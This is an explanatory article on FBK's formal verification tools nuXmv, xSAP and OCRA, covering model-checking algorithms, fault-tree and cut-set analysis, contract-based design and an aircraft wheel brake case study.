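# Formal verification of safety-critical systems at Fondazione Bruno Kessler: nuXmv and xSAP

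## How does nuXmv prove that a design meets its requirements?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Engineers use it for aircraft brakes, railway signalling and spacecraft, where a failure can kill people and tests cover only a small part of the situations that may arise. In model checking, a branch of formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the design, states a property it must have, and runs a program that determines whether every possible behaviour of the model has that property.

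A group at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a non-profit research foundation in Trento, Italy, has built such programs since 1999. Alessandro Cimatti led the group, then called the Embedded Systems unit, from 2006 to 2020, according to FBK Magazine's profile *Alessandro Cimatti*. FBK reorganised into new research centres in January 2021, and Cimatti now directs one of them, the Center for Digital Industry. The verification work continues there in the Formal Methods for Systems and Software Design unit, one of eight units that Cimatti, Antonelli and colleagues describe in *AI for Industry at FBK* (2025).

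nuXmv grew out of NuSMV, which FBK developed with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Trento and first released in 1999. The open-source version, NuSMV 2, was presented in 2002 and is distributed under the LGPL licence. The University of Genoa contributed a solver and part of the bounded checking engine, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *NuSMV* page. Over the following decade, the group added functions to a private version for its industrial projects, then split that code into several tools. One of them became nuXmv, which Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues presented in *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker* (2014). Unlike NuSMV 2, nuXmv is available only as a compiled binary, free for academic or non-commercial use. Other tools use it as their engine, including ones for safety assessment and for checking contracts between components.

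### The model and the property

nuXmv works on transition systems. A transition system has a set of variables, a formula I that describes the initial states, and a formula T that relates the present values of the variables to their next values. The following small system is enough to show what each of the tool's engines can and cannot do:

```
MODULE main
VAR x : integer;
VAR y : integer;
INIT x = 0 & y = 0;
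TRANS next(x) = x + y & next(y) = y + 1;
INVARSPEC x >= 0;
```

The run goes through the (x, y) pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,2), (3,3), (6,4), (10,5) and so on. After k steps, x equals k(k−1)/2, so the property x ≥ 0 holds. The hard part is proving this automatically, without the formula, by a method that still works when the model has thousands of variables.

Requirements usually concern time, so nuXmv accepts them in linear temporal logic (LTL). The main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). The property above is written G (x ≥ 0). F (x ≥ 10) also holds, because x reaches 10 at step 5. FG (x > y) means that from some point on x stays above y, and it holds because x stays above y from step 4 onwards. A property such as G (x ≥ 0), which a single bad state can refute, is a safety property. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually,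 and refuting it requires an infinite run in which that never happens. In either case, the refuting run is called a counterexample. Engineers often value it more than the verdict because it shows how the design goes wrong.

The obvious method, visiting every reachable state, becomes impractical for large designs because each additional true/false variable doubles the number of possible states. With x and y in 8-bit registers, there are 65,536 possible states, and with 32-bit registers, about 1.8 × 10^19. This growth is called the state-explosion problem. With unbounded integers, as in the listing, the number of possible states is infinite.

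The choice of number type also affects the result. With signed 8-bit registers, x reaches 120 at step 16, and the next value, 136, does not fit and wraps round to −120. A proof covers only the model the engineer wrote, and here the property holds for the integer model but fails at step 17 for the register model.

### Sets of states as diagrams

The first way around the state explosion was to handle whole sets of states at once. A formula such as "the top bit of x is 0" describes half of all states in a few symbols, however many states there are. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a formula as a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and shares all identical parts. Two sets are equal exactly when their diagrams are the same, so comparing them takes constant time. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *NuSMV* home page, NuSMV reimplements and extends SMV, the first model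 checker based on BDDs. nuXmv inherits NuSMV's BDD engine.

To check a safety property, the engine starts with the diagram for I, computes the diagram of all states one step away, merges the two and repeats. If the growing set ever includes a state that violates the property, the property is false. If the set stops growing first, it contains every reachable state and the property is true. For the 8-bit model, the set first includes a state with x < 0 after 17 rounds.

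The method's weakness is the size of its diagrams. For some functions, such as the standard example of multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially under every variable order. The method also needs a finite number of bits, so it can't be used on the integer version.

### Bounded model checking

In 1999 Cimatti, with Armin Biere, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu, proposed to do without the diagrams. Their method, bounded model checking, looks for a violation within k steps by writing the whole question as a single formula:

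```
I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ ... ∧ T(sk-1,sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ ... ∨ ¬P(sk))
```

Here s0 to sk are k+1 copies of the variables. The formula is true if they describe a run that starts in an initial state, takes k legal steps, and violates the property P at some point. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over true/false variables can be true, then looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, no violation exists within k steps, and the tool moves on to a larger k. Cimatti received several awards for the work, including a share of the 2018 award of CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification.

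Bounded checking can find errors, as it does on the 8-bit model, where it finds the violation at k = 17. On the integer model, the formula has no solution for k = 1, 100 or 1,000,000, but however large k gets, this does not prove that the requirement holds.

The natural fix is induction, which requires showing that P holds initially and that any step from a state satisfying P leads to another state satisfying P. In the example, the second part fails because the state x = 0, y = −5 satisfies x ≥ 0 but its successor has x = −5. The system never reaches y = −5, but the induction step covers every state that satisfies x ≥ 0, including unreachable ones.

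A stronger version, k-induction, assumes that the property has held for k states in a row. nuXmv implements it and it often succeeds, but it doesn't help here. For k = 3, starting from x = 5 and y = −3 gives x the values 5, 2, 0 and −1, which is three good states followed by a bad one. For any k, starting from y = −k and x = k(k+1)/2 − 1 gives k good states followed by a bad one. Increasing k will therefore never rule out the unreachable states with negative y, so the proof needs a new fact.

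### Inductive invariants and IC3

The new fact is y ≥ 0. Call the conjunction x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 Inv. It meets three conditions, which Xia, Cimatti and colleagues set out in *Avoiding the Shoals* (2024):

1. I implies Inv. The initial state (0,0) satisfies it.
2. Inv and T together imply Inv in the next state. If x and y are both non-negative, so are x + y and y + 1.
3. Inv implies P, trivially in this case.

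A formula that meets all three conditions is an inductive invariant. It describes a set of states that contains every initial state, that no step can leave, and that contains no violation. The conditions are easy to check, and the hard part is finding y ≥ 0.

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, does this automatically. The algorithm keeps a sequence of sets F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 holds the initial states, and each Fi contains every state the system can reach in i steps or fewer, and possibly others. IC3 looks for a state in the latest set that can lead to a violation in one step. In the example, the solver might return x = 0, y = −5. IC3 then checks whether any state in the preceding set leads to (0, −5). F0 contains only (0, 0), whose successor is (0, 1), so IC3 can delete (0, −5) from F1.

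Deleting states one by one would never finish, because y = −6, y = −7 and so on would remain. So before deleting a state, IC3 tries to weaken its description, by dropping the condition on x or widening the one on y, and checks each time that the larger set is still unreachable. If it reaches "y < 0", it deletes all such states at once, which is the same as adding the constraint y ≥ 0. It then tests which constraints still hold after another step and adds those to the next set. When two neighbouring sets are equal, that set is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete. Each query uses one copy of T instead of k copies, so the queries stay small even though the proof covers runs of any length.

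### Integers, reals and the limits of automation

SAT solvers handle only true/false variables, so for integers and reals nuXmv uses MathSAT5, an SMT solver that also decides formulas containing arithmetic, such as x + y < 0. Bounded checking and k-induction work almost unchanged with the SMT solver in place of the SAT solver. IC3 takes more care to adapt because there are infinitely many facts it could learn about integers, such as y ≥ 0, y ≥ −1 and x + 3y ≥ 7, but only finitely many about true/false variables.

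Predicate abstraction reduces the design to a finite number of states. The tool picks a few predicates from the example's text, say x = 0, y = 0 and x ≥ 0, and tracks only which of them are true. It therefore treats (0,1) and (0,−5) as the same state, since both have x = 0 and y ≠ 0. This creates a false alarm in the coarse model, a path from the start through "x = 0, y ≠ 0" to "x < 0". The solver finds that no real run follows that path, and the tool uses a technique called Craig interpolation to extract a new predicate from the reason for the failure. If the new predicate is y ≥ 0, the proof succeeds. If it is y = 1, this false alarm disappears but a longer one remains for the next round. In the form that FBK built into IC3, the solver works with the predicates directly, so the tool never has to compute the full coarse model, a step that Cavada and colleagues identify as a possible bottleneck.

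The rounds may never end. A model with two unbounded integer counters that can be tested for zero can simulate any computer program, so a procedure that could verify every infinite-state model could also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The infinite-state problem is therefore undecidable in general. Any answer nuXmv gives on an infinite-state model is still meant to be correct, but for some models it will never reach one.

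Infinite-state systems also complicate counterexamples. In a finite-state system, every false LTL property has a lasso-shaped counterexample, a finite sequence of states leading into a loop, which the tool can print. In the running example, the property GF (x = 0), "x is 0 infinitely often", is false, but no state ever repeats because y keeps rising, so no such counterexample exists.

In *Extending NUXMV with Timed Transition Systems and Timed Temporal Properties*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues describe Timed nuXmv, which adds variables of type clock. Each step is either an ordinary transition or the passage of some amount of real time, during which all clocks advance together and other variables keep their values. Properties can include deadlines. In the paper's example, a sensor may get stuck at its last value, and a monitor reads it every p time units. The requirement G (fault → F[0,p]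 alarm) means that any fault triggers the alarm within p units. The tool translates the system and its properties into an ordinary transition system and passes it to the existing engines. Because elapsed time never repeats, a counterexample cannot simply loop back to an earlier state, so the tool uses a generalised lasso, in which some variables loop while others grow by a fixed rule. The language is more expressive than that of timed automata, the usual formalism for such systems, but verification is again undecidable.

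### Liveness and the rlive algorithm

Standard constructions turn any LTL property into the form FG q, "q eventually becomes true and stays true", so a tool that can check this form can check any LTL property. A proof must show that every run visits states violating q only finitely often. An older method, k-liveness, starts with a bound on the number of visits and raises it until a safety check succeeds. For FG (x > y) in the example, the bound is four, since x > y fails at (0,0), (0,1), (1,2) and (3,3) and never again.

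The rlive algorithm, which Xia and colleagues built on nuXmv, works as a depth-first search. It looks from the start for a state that violates q, then looks for another from that state's successors, and so on. If it meets the same state twice, it has found a loop and the property is false. On the example, it passes through the four states just listed and then gets stuck at (6,4), from which no further violation is reachable. The safety checker proves this with an inductive invariant, for instance x > y ∧ y ≥ 1. Xia and colleagues call such a region a shoal, because a search that enters it gets stuck. No state inside it can belong to a counterexample, and neither can (3,3), whose only successor lies inside. The search backs up, rules out more states, and ends with a proof once none remain. On problems from recent hardware verification competitions, rlive solved more than any of the rival algorithms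 in the same time.

That version covers finite-state systems. With integers, there may be no bound on the number of visits. Suppose y may start at any integer and the property is FG (y ≥ 0). A run that starts at y = −n violates y ≥ 0 exactly n times, so every run satisfies the property, but no single bound holds for all runs. *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) handles this by adding arguments like those used to prove that programs terminate, such as the fact that a negative integer that keeps rising must eventually stop being negative. On 835 benchmark problems, the implementation solved 613, against 591 for the best earlier method, and was on average 6.47 times as fast on the problems both could solve. The earlier method solved 34 problems that the new one missed. The paper also gives a small system on which the new method fails although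 the property holds, in which a loop lowers a counter twice and raises it once in between.

They built the infinite-state version into ic3ia, a separate open-source checker. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *New API and bug fixes* announcement shows that nuXmv has only the finite-state version, added in version 2.2.0. The main new feature of that release is a C programming interface that lets other software call the model checker directly, with a Python wrapper to follow. The interface's reference manual, Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Software Description Document* (2026), is dated 2 April 2026, so the release dates from about that time. The previous version, 2.1.0, came out on 29 November 2024, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Release notes*.

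### How it compares

Two comparisons from 2026 include nuXmv, and both come from developers of competing tools. *Pono 2.0* (Perez-Lopez, Chien and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker from Stanford and compares it with nuXmv on safety properties. nuXmv 2.1.0 solved 89 of the 99 problems with real arithmetic, and Pono solved 85. Pono solved 783 of the 796 problems with integers, slightly more than nuXmv. The Pono team criticizes nuXmv for being closed-source and working only with MathSAT5, which prevents outsiders from extending it or swapping in a better solver.

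Rosarius (2026), in *Verifying LTL for Infinite State Systems via Termination Analysis*, ran five tools on 318 C programs with four LTL formulas each, for a total of 1,272 problems, with a limit of one minute per problem. nuXmv solved 1,121, behind MoAT, Rosarius's own tool, with 1,222 and MuVal with 1,212. Most of the gap between nuXmv and MoAT comes from one formula, which requires that the program terminate and that a certain variable never go negative. nuXmv proved it for 5 programs and MoAT for 65. On the other three formulas, the two were within a dozen problems of each other. MoAT relies on dedicated termination provers, so the result probably reflects that nuXmv is stronger at safety checking and finding counterexamples than at proving termination. Another tool is a better first choice for proving that an integer program always terminates.

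### Who checks the checker?

Like other large programs, model checkers have bugs. When the FBK team compared timed nuXmv with competing tools, one of them, CTAV, reported a counterexample to a true property. nuXmv's users can't inspect its source code, so a safety authority needs another reason to trust it when it reports that a property is true.

If a property fails, nuXmv prints a counterexample that anyone can replay step by step against the model. Model checkers usually give no evidence that a property holds, as Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta point out in *Certifying rlive* (2025). A bounded check that finds no violation shows only that there is none up to depth k, and on a hard infinite-state model the tool may run until the user stops it.

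The remedy is for the checker to output a proof that a different program can verify. For safety properties, the inductive invariant serves as this certificate. A reader can confirm by hand that x ≥ 0 ∧ y ≥ 0 meets the three conditions, and a second, independent solver can do the same for industrial models. If the invariant passes, it doesn't matter how IC3 found it or whether IC3's code has bugs.

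Liveness proofs are harder to turn into certificates, but Sindoni and colleagues show that for rlive the shoals are enough. Using the theorem prover PVS, they proved a general rule that derives FG q from a suitable sequence of shoals. For each new problem, a prototype built on nuXmv exports its shoals and one further invariant, a short script translates them, and PVS checks that they fit the rule. Users then have to trust PVS, the solver it calls and the script, but no longer nuXmv. PVS confirmed 41 of the 53 properties that nuXmv had proved within 20 minutes, and ran out of memory on the other 12. Checking almost always took longer than the original proof, mainly because of how PVS expands long formulas, which the researchers regard as a limit of the prototype and not of the method. The exporter handles only finite-state systems. FBK's announcement of version 2.2.0 lists rlive among the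 additions but does not mention certificates, so an ordinary user should still expect nuXmv to report only "true", without a certificate.

Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) developed another way to check the results of BDD engines in *iSMC*, a model checker from the Technical University of Munich. After solving a problem, iSMC responds to a series of random queries about its computation, expressed as polynomials over a large finite field, and a small verifier program checks the responses. In their experiments, the probability of the verifier accepting a false result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, and the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. Solving was on average 5.84 times slower than in NuSMV. iSMC reads simple true/false models in NuSMV's format, but it checks properties written in CTL, a different temporal logic from LTL, so it can't yet certify the LTL results that nuXmv's users mostly want.

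## How do xSAP and OCRA find the faults that would break a design?

Design models usually describe components that work. A proof about such a model of a brake applies only if the valves never jam and the pumps never lose pressure. Once an engineer adds those faults to the model, a yes-or-no answer isn't much use, because nearly every safety property is false if enough parts break. The model checker also prints only one counterexample, which might be a run in which every valve jams at once.

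Civil aviation safety rules require that no single failure lead to a catastrophic hazard, and they set a maximum probability for each class of hazard. FBK and Boeing studied an aircraft brake system under these rules. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues conclude that proving or disproving properties is not sufficient. Engineers also need to know which combinations of faults cause a hazard so that they can compare candidate designs.

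FBK's xSAP computes those combinations. It uses nuXmv's modelling language and engines. It replaced FSAP, an FBK tool whose development began in 2001. FBK restricts xSAP to non-commercial or academic use, according to the tool's home page, *The xSAP safety analysis platform*.

### Adding faults to the model

The engineer starts from the nominal model, which contains no faults. One component in the brake study is a meter valve, which passes hydraulic pressure on to a wheel brake when it receives an electrical or a mechanical command. With shortened variable names, its whole behaviour fits on one line:

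```
p_out := (elec | mech) ? p_in : 0
```

If either command is on, the outlet pressure equals the inlet pressure, and otherwise it is 0. The valve has one requirement, that pressure leaves it exactly when a command is on and pressure arrives:

```
G (((elec | mech) & p_in > 0) <-> p_out > 0)
```

Next, the engineer chooses failure modes from a library. Each combines an effect with a rule for how the fault comes and goes. The effects in FBK's *xSAP User Manual* (2019) include an output stuck at a given value, frozen at its last value, inverted, random, or falling step by step. A fault may be permanent, or transient if the component can recover. For the valve's "failed closed" mode, the Boeing study uses a permanent fault that holds p_out at 0, with a probability of 3.25 × 10⁻⁶. The tool accepts the probability without a time unit, so the engineer has to make sure that the probabilities of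 all faults cover the same period.

xSAP then performs the fault extension, which adds the chosen failures to the model automatically. In effect, the valve becomes:

```
p_out := failed_closed ? 0 : ((elec | mech) ? p_in : 0)
```

The new variable, failed_closed, starts false, may turn true at any step, and then stays true. While it is false, the valve behaves as before. Once it is true, the valve breaks its requirement as soon as a command arrives while there is pressure at the inlet.

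In the Boeing study, the extended models, which include the faults, were typically two to three times as large as the originals. If engineers wrote the extended model by hand, they would have two models to maintain, and a design change might be made in only one of them. Generating the extended model from the original prevents that. A failure mode that nobody thought of will still be missing from every result.

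### Minimal cut sets and their probability

The engineer now names the top-level event, usually the violation of a requirement. A set of faults is a cut set if the extended model has at least one run in which exactly those faults occur and the top-level event happens. A cut set is minimal if it contains no smaller cut set.

Here is an invented example. Two independent valves, V1 and V2, feed one brake, and either can supply enough pressure alone. Each fails closed with the probability given above. The top-level event is loss of braking, and the only minimal cut set is {V1, V2}. Its probability is the product of the two:

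```
(3.25 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 1.06 × 10⁻¹¹
```

Now suppose that both valves draw on a shared pump, P, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The pump's failure alone is enough to lose the brake, so {P} is a second minimal cut set, about 950,000 times as likely as the double valve failure. The redundant valve now hardly matters and a better valve would hardly help, so the engineer should add a second pump.

The set {P, V1} also leads to loss of braking, but it isn't minimal, because braking is lost even if V1 works. Of the eight possible combinations of the three faults, five are cut sets, and two of those are minimal. The minimal sets are enough to determine the other three, each of which is a minimal set with extra faults added.

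A fault tree shows the same result as a diagram. The top-level event sits above an OR gate with P on one branch and, on the other, an AND gate that joins V1 and V2. To compute the total probability, xSAP stores the tree as a binary decision diagram and splits on one fault at a time. If the pump fails, the brake is certainly lost, and if it works, both valves must fail:

```
10⁻⁵ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 1.06 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 1.000001 × 10⁻⁵
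```

The split avoids double-counting the rare case in which all three fail. According to *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015), xSAP can also export the formula as Python or Matlab code, so engineers can try other failure rates without repeating the search.

xSAP's calculation tends to overestimate the event's probability in one way, by treating the event as certain whenever the faults in a cut set occur. Faults form a cut set if they lead to the event in at least one run, but some do harm only at a particular moment or after a particular command.

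### Searching for the cut sets

With three faults, a person can go through all eight combinations. The brake models have 261 fault variables, which gives 2²⁶¹ combinations, so xSAP leaves the search to the model checker. It treats the fault variables as parameters, unknowns whose harmful values the search has to find. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Ask whether the extended model can reach the top-level event.
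2. If it can, read off the faults in the counterexample and drop any that aren't needed.
3. Exclude that set and every larger set that contains it.
4. Repeat until the checker proves that no remaining combination reaches the event.

Step 3 assumes monotonicity, meaning that an additional fault never prevents the hazard. This assumption is usually reasonable for aircraft systems, but it can be wrong for electronic circuits, where a second inverted signal may cancel the first. Assuming monotonicity there makes the design look less safe than it is. xSAP also has an analysis that does not make this assumption.

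Step 2 is the difficult part. *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues) changes the solver inside IC3 so that it tries "no fault" first for every fault variable and switches a fault on only when it has to. The change took about 20 lines of code and made the search much faster, but it doesn't guarantee minimal sets, because IC3 examines short runs before long ones and a large set of faults may cause the hazard in fewer steps than a small one. The paper gives a model with N faults in which any single fault can cause the hazard, but shorter runs to the hazard need more faults. The search has to go through roughly 2ᴺ sets, more than a million for 20 faults, before it is left with only the N single faults.

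xSAP searches for minimal cut sets in order of size. It first allows at most one fault, finds every cut set of that size, and excludes all larger sets that contain one. Then it allows two faults, then three. Any cut set it finds is minimal because it has already checked all smaller sets. After each size, xSAP tests whether the inductive invariant IC3 has just built rules out the hazard for all remaining fault combinations, however large. If so, the search ends. Otherwise, xSAP passes the invariant to the next round so that IC3 doesn't have to start from scratch.

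With a one-hour limit per problem, this method solved 72 of 94 avionics problems, while the group's older method, based on decision diagrams, solved 5. The version with only the 20-line change solved 70 and was often faster on the easier problems, but it solved 4 of the 28 wheel brake problems, while the search by size solved 6.

### What an unfinished run guarantees

No method finished the remaining 22 wheel brake problems. The search by size is still useful for these because an engineer can stop it at any point and use the results so far, hence the word "anytime" in the paper's title. Every set found by then is a minimal cut set, and the list is complete up to the last size the search finished. xSAP also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the top-level event. The lower bound is the probability that at least one of the cut sets found so far occurs. The upper bound is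 1 minus the total probability of all combinations that xSAP has proved harmless.

In the invented example, the round for single faults finds {P} and proves that V1 alone and V2 alone are harmless. Only {V1, V2} remains unexamined. The probability therefore lies between 1.000000 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.000001 × 10⁻⁵, and the engineer could stop there.

The bounds close almost as quickly on a real model. For loss of all wheel braking in one variant of the brake system, they developed as follows:

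| Sizes finished | Time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 faults | 3.7 s | 4.49998 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.78569 × 10⁻⁹ |
| up to 3 faults | 27.9 s | 4.50520 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.53682 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| up to 4 faults | 96.8 s | 4.50520 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.50522 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the rest of the hour, the search found 38,950 sets of five faults but did not finish. These sets made no visible difference to the probability. Safety engineers have long ignored large fault combinations because they are so unlikely, and here the tool can quantify what they ignore. The bounds were loose for only one hazard, whose probability lay between 10⁻²⁸ and 4 × 10⁻²², too small for the gap to matter.

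### Faults with a shared cause

All these probabilities hold only if faults are independent. Bittner and colleagues give the example of an engine burst, whose debris can destroy several components at once. Suppose that, in the invented example, one piece of debris could disable both valves, with probability 10⁻⁷. That event would be nearly 10,000 times as likely as two independent valve failures.

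Common cause analysis covers single events that trigger several faults. The engineer declares the shared event, gives it a probability, and lists the faults it triggers, either at once or in sequence with set delays. xSAP then treats the event as one more fault. The user manual has an example with three generators that supply three electrical lines through six circuit breakers. The system has 26 minimal cut sets for loss of power on at least one line, each with at least three faults. After the engineer adds a common cause that stops two generators together, power can be lost with only two faults, the common cause and a failure of the third generator or its breaker.

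xSAP works out the consequences of a common cause but doesn't discover it. Somebody has to notice that two supposedly independent valves sit next to the same engine. If nobody does, the probability comes out far too low, however exact the calculation.

### Effects, timing and diagnosis

Fault trees start from the hazard and work back to its causes. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the faults and lists the requirements that each fault or combination of faults breaks. Its tables are longer because they include combinations that aren't minimal. For the generator example, the table has 179 rows for combinations of up to four faults, compared with the 26 minimal cut sets. In one row, a breaker sticks closed in front of a generator that has already failed, so the breaker fault makes no difference.

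Unlike either of these, a timed failure propagation graph shows how quickly a fault's effects spread. Its arrows lead from the fault to each successive effect. In the manual's example, a generator stops, its battery runs low and then goes flat, and a sensor loses power. Each arrow has a minimum and a maximum delay and a list of the operating modes in which it applies. In one backup mode, for instance, the first battery feeds both sensors, so its failure spreads further. xSAP can build such a graph from the model, narrow the delay ranges, and check that the graph covers every run of the model.

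Spacecraft and aircraft also need software that detects faults during operation. Sensors rarely show a fault directly, so xSAP's analysis of fault detection and isolation checks whether the available measurements are sufficient. It searches for two runs with identical sensor readings, where the fault occurs in only one. If such a pair exists, no software can reliably detect the fault from those readings. In the invented brake, a single pressure sensor at the wheel can't distinguish a failed pump from two failed valves, but adding a second sensor between the pump and the valves makes this possible. When a fault is detectable, xSAP can generate the detector and find the smallest set of sensors it needs.

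### Contracts between components

xSAP analyses the whole extended model at once, which becomes slow as the design grows. OCRA, another FBK tool, divides the work along the structure of the design. Every component gets a contract, which consists of an assumption that its surroundings must satisfy and a guarantee that the component must satisfy in return. The meter valve's contract assumes nothing, and its guarantee is the requirement given earlier.

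When an engineer divides a component into parts, OCRA checks whether the contracts of the parts are strong enough to replace the contract of the whole. This is called contract refinement. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, in *OCRA*, reduce it to a set of logical formulas. If the whole has assumption A and guarantee G, and the parts have A1, G1 to An, Gn, then, leaving out how the parts are wired together, the formulas are:

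```
((A1 -> G1) & ... & (An -> Gn)) -> (A -> G)
(A & every (Aj -> Gj) with j ≠ i) -> Ai        for each part i
```

The first formula means that if all the parts satisfy their contracts, so does the whole. The second means that the outside world and the other parts together satisfy part i's assumptions. Many other tools only check what a component does if its assumptions hold, so a component passes trivially when its surroundings violate them, a mistake that OCRA's second formula catches.

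Assumptions and guarantees are LTL formulas, so each of these conditions is also an LTL formula. The refinement is correct exactly when all the conditions are valid, meaning true on every possible run. OCRA passes them to a model checker, which searches for a run on which one is false.

Suppose the invented brake must receive pressure whenever the pilot presses the pedal, but the engineer has written contracts only for the two valves. OCRA would return a run in which the pilot brakes, no pressure reaches the valves, and the brake does nothing, because the design lacks a pump. Adding a pump with the guarantee "outlet pressure is always above 0" repairs the refinement. The engineer has found the gap before anyone has modelled how a valve or a pump behaves.

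Once those models exist, OCRA checks each one, such as the meter valve's single line of behaviour, separately against its own contract. If a supplier later changes the valve, only the valve's check has to run again. Together, the local checks prove that the whole system meets the requirement.

For contracts in ordinary LTL, OCRA can in principle settle every check. Its language also allows continuous time and real-valued quantities, which make the problem undecidable, so the tool is more useful for finding errors than for proving that there are none. The main drawback is the human effort required. Cimatti, Demasi and Tonetta point out in *Tightening a Contract Refinement* that the approach shifts part of the complexity to the designer, who has to write the contracts. Each design in the Boeing study needed between 121 and 142 of them. The latest release FBK lists is version 2.1.0, from 2021.

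### Fault trees built from contracts

OCRA can also build a fault tree from contracts, a method Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues added in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*. For each contract, the tool adds a variable that means "this component breaks its contract", so the engineer doesn't choose any failure modes. It then works out, one level at a time, which parts' broken contracts could make the whole component break its own contract.

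The result is a hierarchical tree that follows the architecture. "Loss of braking" might have "hydraulic supply fails" below it, with "pump breaks its contract" below that, and so on down to the smallest parts. xSAP's trees are flat, with every minimal cut set directly below the top-level event, so they are hard to read when they have tens of thousands of branches. Hierarchical trees are also quicker to compute, because each step involves a handful of contracts instead of the whole model. For the Boeing study, OCRA took a few minutes to produce them for all the top-level requirements, including some for which xSAP had not found every cut set after ten hours.

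The contract tree is less precise because a broken contract covers every way of breaking it, including ways that don't contribute to the hazard. The meter valve breaks its contract if it fails closed, and also if it fails open and lets pressure through without a command. In the invented brake, a valve stuck open still delivers pressure, so the combination "V1 open, V2 closed" does not cause loss of braking. The contract tree treats this combination the same as both valves failing closed, because it records only that both valves broke their contracts. If failing open were as likely as failing closed, each valve would break its contract with probability 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the tree would put the probability of the double valve failure at 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹, four times the true figure.

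The tree may include harmless combinations of faults, but it doesn't leave out dangerous ones. The harmless combinations could still lead a company to reject a sound design or pay for a backup it doesn't need. In the Boeing study, Bozzano and colleagues treat the two kinds of tree as complementary and describe measuring the size of the overstatement as an open problem. In the valve example, separate contracts for "opens on command" and "stays shut otherwise" would remove the overstatement, but the designer would have to write more contracts.

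## What did the tools find in aerospace and railway projects?

FBK and Boeing applied nuXmv, xSAP and OCRA together to the aircraft wheel brake used in several examples above. When Bozzano and colleagues published the study in 2015, they knew of no other significant case study that combined contracts, model checking and automatically generated fault trees. The models and results can be downloaded from FBK's project page, *AIR6110*.

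The page is named after AIR6110, a document that SAE, an engineering society, published in 2011. The document is a worked example of how to develop an aircraft system under SAE's recommended practices, which the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts as a way to show compliance with its regulations. The example uses a hypothetical aircraft, the S18, which carries 300 to 350 passengers and has eight braked wheels on two main landing gears.

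### The brake and its five architectures

In normal operation, the green hydraulic circuit supplies a separate valve for each wheel. A computer called the control unit reads the pedal sensors, opens the valves electrically and releases the brake on any wheel that skids. If the green circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to the blue circuit, in which the pedals work the valves mechanically and the wheels brake in pairs. If the blue pump also fails, an accumulator supplies stored pressure.

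AIR6110 develops this design in four steps. FBK and Boeing added a fifth variant, Arch2bis.

| Architecture | Control | Hydraulics |
|---|---|---|
| Arch1 | one control unit | one circuit with an accumulator |
| Arch2 | two control units | green and blue circuits, accumulator downstream of the selector valve |
| Arch2bis | as Arch2 | as Arch4 |
| Arch3 | one control unit with two channels | as Arch2 |
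| Arch4 | as Arch3 | accumulator upstream of the selector valve, which also switches when the control system is invalid |

The models leave out much of a real brake. Time advances in discrete steps, and every component except the wheel reacts within the same step. Pressure is a whole number from 0 to 10, commands are on or off, and a wheel either rolls or stands still. The accumulator never runs empty, because the models don't represent how much pressure it takes to stop the aircraft. A proof on these models therefore can't show that the reserve is large enough.

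### The misplaced accumulator

All the original checks on Arch2 succeeded. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2014) explains that the team then added a requirement from AIR6110 that the blue circuit must not operate while the green one does. OCRA's check failed and produced a counterexample. In the counterexample, the green circuit is supplying wheel 8 when the blue pump stops, and the accumulator releases its pressure as designed. The selector valve can't block that pressure because the accumulator is downstream of the valve. When the pilot presses the right pedal, wheel 8 receives pressure from both circuits.

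When components fail, the same layout can cause inadvertent braking. If the accumulator and a blue-circuit meter valve both stick open, two wheels brake without anyone pressing a pedal. xSAP found 19 minimal cut sets of two faults for inadvertent braking of a given wheel in Arch2. Seven of them result from the accumulator's position and are absent from Arch2bis and Arch4.

AIR6110 reports the problem only for Arch3, after its engineers have already compared the control systems of Arch2 and Arch3 on cost and maintenance using the flawed hydraulics. The FBK and Boeing team knew about the flaw in Arch3 and looked for it in Arch2, so OCRA's counterexample confirmed a suspicion. The seven cut sets are better evidence for the method because they follow from the original safety requirement and would have appeared even if the team hadn't known about the flaw.

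The team also found a gap in AIR6110 during the safety assessment of an earlier version of its model. The document's diagrams merge the commands of the two control units through OR gates, so a failed unit could keep sending commands to the brakes. The team replaced the gates with switches that ignore commands from an invalid unit.

### Running times

The team checked each fault-free model in three ways, with these times in seconds:

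| Architecture | Contracts (OCRA) | IC3 on the whole model | Decision diagrams on the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch1 | 1,428 | 57 | 38 |
| Arch2 | 103 | 153 | 2,701 |
| Arch2bis | 34 | 153 | 3,070 |
| Arch3 | 74 | 159 | 2,936 |
| Arch4 | 31 | 159 | 3,430 |

For Arch4, the contract-based check was about five times as fast as IC3 and 110 times as fast as decision diagrams. The last column understates the disadvantage of decision diagrams, because that engine couldn't build the original models until the team used nuXmv to remove redundant variables. The contract checks are independent of each other, and the longest one for Arch4 took 1.8 seconds, so with enough processors they would all finish in about that time.

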